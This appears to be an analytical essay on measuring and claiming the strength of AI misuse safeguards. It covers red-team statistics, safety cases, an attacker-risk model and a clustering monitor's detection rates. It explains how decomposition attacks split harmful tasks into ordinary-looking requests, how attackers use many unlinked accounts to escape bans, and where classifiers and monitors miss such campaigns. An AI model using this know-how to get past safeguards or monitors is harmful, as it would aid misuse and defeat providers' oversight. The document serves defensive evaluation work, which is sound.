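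In their 2026 work, Cunningham and colleagues count queries and high-risk findings as well as hours. A high-risk finding is an attack that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

| Version of the classifiers | Red-team queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
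| Reads each reply together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Two stages, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

A rate per query lets evaluators compare tests of different sizes, but one finding is too few to rank the production version with confidence. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 findings on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The difference between the production and two-stage versions could easily be luck. The rewards and questions also changed between some tests.

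Cunningham and colleagues put the effort on the production version at 1,736 hours and note that its only high-risk finding took 30 hours, the longest minimum time for any version. A minimum tends to fall as the number of findings grows, so this comparison favours a version with one finding over a version with thirteen. Their figures also work out at about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests that at least some testers used automated tools. Measuring effort in hours doesn't distinguish a person typing attacks by hand from a person supervising a hundred automated ones.

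Hours of testing are more informative when evaluators also report the longest time any one person spent, the testers' expertise, their tools and computing costs, what they knew about the defence, and which version they attacked. For a stateful defence, it also helps to report how many unlinked accounts the testers used.

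## What may be claimed for a defence, and on what evidence?

A provider deciding whether to release a model has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an attack success rate alone doesn't show this. The provider also needs a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes its definition of a safety case from a British Ministry of Defence standard, distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful task even without safeguards. If the model can do it, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep attackers from using that ability. Decomposition weakens both arguments, because a model that can't complete a parent task may still supply the one piece that the attacker's own model lacks.

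### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published a five-step procedure for developers in February 2025. According to UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming
2. describe the safeguards
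3. gather evidence that they work
4. plan regular reassessments
5. justify in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute also advises developers to have outsiders gather or check the evidence. The steps don't specify how strong the evidence has to be. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a problem of thresholds, since a developer can't base a decision on a measurement without knowing which value corresponds to an acceptable risk.

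Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, written with researchers from the institute, propose a way to connect the two. Their attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The developer then plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time each red-teamer spent getting past the safeguards.

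A model of the attacker turns this time into risk. Let r be the number of answers he has obtained, Q the number he can use per day, and E(r) the time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. With an unprotected model, he has r answers after r/Q days. With safeguards he reaches the same point later, so

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days.

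For example, suppose 20 novices a year attempt an attack that needs 60 answers, and each can use two answers a day. An unprotected model supplies all 60 in 30 days, and a novice who has them all has a 10 per cent chance of success. If half the novices persist for 30 days, an average of one attack a year succeeds (20 × 0.5 × 0.1). Now suppose safeguards add 90 days to the time needed to get the answers. If only one novice in 20 persists for the full 120 days, the average falls to 0.1 a year (20 × 0.05 × 0.1). The developer multiplies this average by the damage per successful attack, subtracts the harm expected without the model, and compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance.

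In Clymer and colleagues' model, safeguards reduce risk only by making attackers give up. The result therefore depends on how long attackers would persist, which experts have to estimate. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally more helpful than having no model.

### Why one request or account does not predict a campaign

The calculation assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model, and only take longer. Clymer and colleagues list this among six assumptions. They say some of the six are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Decomposition undermines this one most. In the example, an attacker might replace the 60 forbidden questions with ordinary ones that nearly all pass. If planning takes him five days, he finishes after 35 days instead of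 120. Nearly half the novices would persist that long, so the expected number of successes returns to almost one a year, about ten times the developer's estimate.

The proposed test would find some of these attacks, because red-teamers may split a request into parts, use other AI models and assemble an answer from several conversations. However, they are scored on each listed request separately, so they have no reason to look for a way to complete the parent task without the listed requests, or to work out which of those requests a good local model makes unnecessary.

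Effort on single requests can overstate or understate the effort needed to complete a task. If a tester needs ten hours to find a way of splitting a task that then works for all six pieces, multiplying the first result by six gives 60 hours when the actual total is ten. A ledger that withholds only the last piece leads to an underestimate, because it may release five pieces within minutes and never release the sixth. Testers who can choose any request in any order could collect five pieces from each of many tasks, and their curves would suggest a weak defence even though they had not completed any task. An evaluator can avoid both errors by measuring the total effort needed to complete each parent task.

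Account bans raise a similar problem. Constant bans would slow the testers and make the results erratic, so the main test leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the testers can't use. This works if every lost account takes about the same time to replace. But an attacker who bought fifty accounts beforehand loses almost no time to a ban, unless it leads investigators to the other forty-nine and ends the campaign. If the sub-requests look ordinary enough, he may never be banned.

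The safety case also relies on the developer responding in time. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access after tests show rising risk. In a simulation with example values, risk exceeded the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak was released, so one month was soon enough. They acknowledge that such a case is difficult to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. A decomposition attack with six sub-requests fits that description. The attacker may have all his answers in an afternoon, and he will still have them if the developer restricts access a month later, even if he needs months of laboratory work to use them.

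The developer may not learn of the attack. In the example case, it retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on jailbreaks caught by its output classifiers, reported online or submitted by bounty hunters. A decomposition attack may contain no forbidden answer for a classifier to catch, and if the attacker keeps the method private, the developer has nothing to patch.

Finally, the developer has to show that its safeguards stay switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a different population from the public, so this doesn't show that an attacker got through. But an evaluator who tested only the public service would have missed the gap, so a safety case has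 to list every way of accessing the model.

### What a bounded claim has to state

A provider can make a narrower claim than a full safety case by stating what its defence stops, at what cost and under which conditions. Such a claim is easier to check because it doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers exist or how much damage they would do.

A claim for a defence should first state which parent tasks it covers and what counts as completing one. When there are too many routes to harm to test them all, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If attackers can't complete those, they probably can't complete the rest. For a decomposition defence, this means choosing the tasks whose pieces look most ordinary. Sun and colleagues count a task as complete when the attacker holds every piece, even if errors in the service's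 answers would spoil the final product, so the defence gets no credit for the model's mistakes. A provider that counts only working products should say so, because the attackers' success rate may rise when the provider releases a more accurate model.

A claim for a defence must state both the attacker's budget and the provider's rule for linking accounts. A budget of "twenty accounts" is hard to interpret unless the provider also says whether it links accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. The claim must also state how often the defence hinders honest users, with a separate rate for matched controls.

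A claim about a defence can be badly misleading if it leaves out what happens after a block. The service may refuse one request and accept a reworded version a minute later, or it may close the account and have someone investigate. The timing of the block also matters because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a service that displays its answer as it writes can't recall the part it has already shown. If a monitor needs the generated text to decide, the provider must either delay every answer or accept that some of the text will reach the user before a block.

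The claim also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner, such as the release of a clearly stronger open model or a change to the monitor. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, for example through a bounty programme, because it is hard to predict from one test how well safeguards will hold until the next.

### Rewriting a claim about the clustering monitor

Suppose a provider adopts the clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 and announces: "Our monitor catches distributed attacks." The published results support something closer to this:

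A test published in May 2026 used 50 recorded campaigns in which the open model gpt-oss-120b had split hacking exercises among GPT-5.2 agents. It also included 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. The monitor refused at least one request in 65.8 per cent of the campaigns and in 1.47 per cent of the benign conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55 per cent of the campaigns.

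A provider willing to refuse 4.3 per cent of benign conversations could claim 85 per cent instead of 65.8 per cent, but either figure needs a margin of error. With 50 campaigns, the 95 per cent interval around 65.8 per cent runs from about 52 to 77 per cent, even if the campaigns were independent. Repeating the test five times with new benign traffic doesn't narrow the interval much, because the attacks stayed the same.

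The longer version is also closer to the researchers' own conclusion that the monitor "helps to catch but does not solve" distributed misuse. The table compares their test with what a stronger claim would require.

| Part of the claim | What the test covered | What a stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent tasks | Hacking exercises | Realistic intrusions, and tasks with more ordinary pieces |
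| Attacker budget | One weak planning model with GPT-5.2 agents | Stronger planners, with limits on accounts, attempts and skilled hours |
| Success threshold | Whether the monitor refused any harmful request | The share of parent tasks that attackers completed |
| Cost to honest users | Programming and web conversations | Matched controls, such as authorised security testing |
| What the defence can link | Text from every account, with session labels | Long gaps between requests and a realistic share of attacks |
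| After a block | Recorded campaigns that could not respond | Retries with new wording and from new accounts |
| Expiry | Only the date of the test | A retest when better open models appear |

The success threshold is the most serious gap. Without a monitor, the attack completed 36.7 per cent of ten hard exercises. If the same rate held for the 50 campaigns, the attack success rate against the monitor could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor permanently stopped every campaign that would have succeeded, to 36.7 per cent, if attackers recovered from every refusal. To narrow this range, evaluators would have to let the attacker continue after each refusal and count completed tasks. The two-month red-teaming effort could have supplied this count, but its published detection rates cover other attacks.

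The choice of planning model also limits the claim. GLM-5, a newer open model, solved 90 per cent of the same ten exercises both without help and when it delegated disguised jobs to GPT-5.2 agents. An attacker with GLM-5 therefore gained nothing from the service on these exercises, and the claim was already out of date for that attacker when it was made. A stronger claim needs harder tasks on which the best available open model still fails.

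With better evidence, a provider might be able to say that an attacker with $10,000, 20 unlinked accounts, 150 hours of skilled work and the best open model of January 2027 completes at most 5 of 100 listed tasks, even with retries, while the defence refuses at most 1 per cent of matched controls. It might add that the claim expires after four months. These numbers are invented, and the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that monitoring traffic alone would rarely support such a claim. The provider would probably also need evidence that it can link accounts reliably, that new identities are expensive, or that it controls how people use the answers.

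### What developers claim now

Developers already state some parts of such a claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to jailbreaks as a function of attacker budget, measured in attempts. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is demanding, because a model that resisted each attempt 99 per cent of the time, independently, would survive 100 attempts only 37 per cent of the time. The attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and OpenAI did not use them in the model's safety training.

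However, the measure doesn't work for decomposition attacks, which can succeed without the model giving any unsafe answer. OpenAI also runs these tests on the model without its production safeguards, such as classifiers, so the tests measure only one layer of the defence.

The card describes two safeguards that use information from beyond a single request. One combines safety signals from several conversations, and OpenAI reports testing it on conversations about self-harm and violence. The other makes the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. This could make it harder for flagged users to split up a harmful task, without turning away honest users who haven't been flagged. Its value against decomposition depends on how hard it is for an attacker to return with an account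 that OpenAI can't link to the flagged one. OpenAI also restricts access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, which protects those functions without requiring a monitor to recognise every harmful combination of requests.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 covers a similar range of measures, including real-time classifiers, later review of stored traffic, access controls, a bounty programme and rapid response. Anthropic assesses the risk from highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks separately from other threats. It says cybersecurity has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and it has proposed one and invited researchers to report jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. A common scale would help people compare findings, but a scale for single jailbreaks may not fit an attack in which every step is acceptable on its own.

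The security company NeuralTrust describes the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as a two-stage system. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. The safeguards allow anyone to look for flaws in source code, because programmers need this to secure their own software, but block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want. An evaluator testing split tasks would therefore have to assume that any attacker can openly use the model for one subtask, finding flaws in source code.

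Developers also cite what they have seen in use. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says the cases it found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It reports finding no malicious activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos, and mentions the additional safeguards on those two models. The safeguards may well have deterred attackers, but a careful decomposition attack would probably not appear in a report of this kind.

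None of these statements gives the number of unlinked accounts or the total effort an attacker would need to complete a split task. The closest published figures for effort, such as the 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the production version of Anthropic's classifiers, are for jailbreaks. A customer or regulator can't infer from them how well the same service would resist a patient attacker with twenty accounts.

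### Objections to bounded claims

A provider could choose a budget that it knows its defence will withstand. Even a budget chosen in good faith can leave out important attackers. The example safety case, for instance, assumes a novice with $30,000, which excludes organised criminal groups. Stating the budget lets outsiders see who is missing, but doesn't solve the problem. A regulator or independent evaluator could instead set the budget before testing, based on the threat. The provider could also publish the lowest budget at which an attack succeeded and the highest at which the defence held. To make sure that testers try hard, Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them for successful attacks and excluding those who own shares in the developer or would otherwise gain from a release.

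Publishing the attacker budget at which a defence fails could also help attackers. Someone who reads that a defence holds against 20 accounts but fails against 50 knows how many to buy. The danger is greatest when a small budget is enough, which is also when customers most need a warning. A provider can give the exact figures to regulators and independent evaluators, publish a broad range, and release the details after fixing the weakness. UK AISI accepts that developers needn't share every sensitive detail with everyone, and suggests publishing redacted versions of the justification. Secrecy offers limited protection, because attackers also learn about a defence when it blocks them. If a defence works only while its limits stay secret, the provider should include that condition in the claim.

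A defence that only delays attackers can still be valuable, though a strict test might count it as a failure. The delay may make some attackers give up, and it gives investigators time to find the others. It also gives defenders time to repair vulnerable software, perhaps with the same AI models. The provider can get credit for this by making a bounded claim that states the delay in days or dollars. Whether the delay is worth the burden on honest users depends on what others can do in that time. Two days may be enough to replace a stolen password, but not to update the control systems of a power grid.

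The hardest objection is that a strong defence on one service may prevent little harm if an open model can do the whole task, or if another provider will answer the blocked sub-requests. The example safety case accounts for this by subtracting the risk that would exist without the developer's own assistant. That is reasonable for estimating the risk one release adds, but suppose two services offer the same dangerous help behind equally weak defences. Each adds almost no risk by this measure, because attackers could use the other. Yet the harm would fall sharply if both improved their defences, assuming that no open model offers the same help. Regulators could expose this shared risk by asking every provider for the total risk from attacks that use its service, as well as the risk it adds. They could also test how much of a parent task attackers can complete using several services together.
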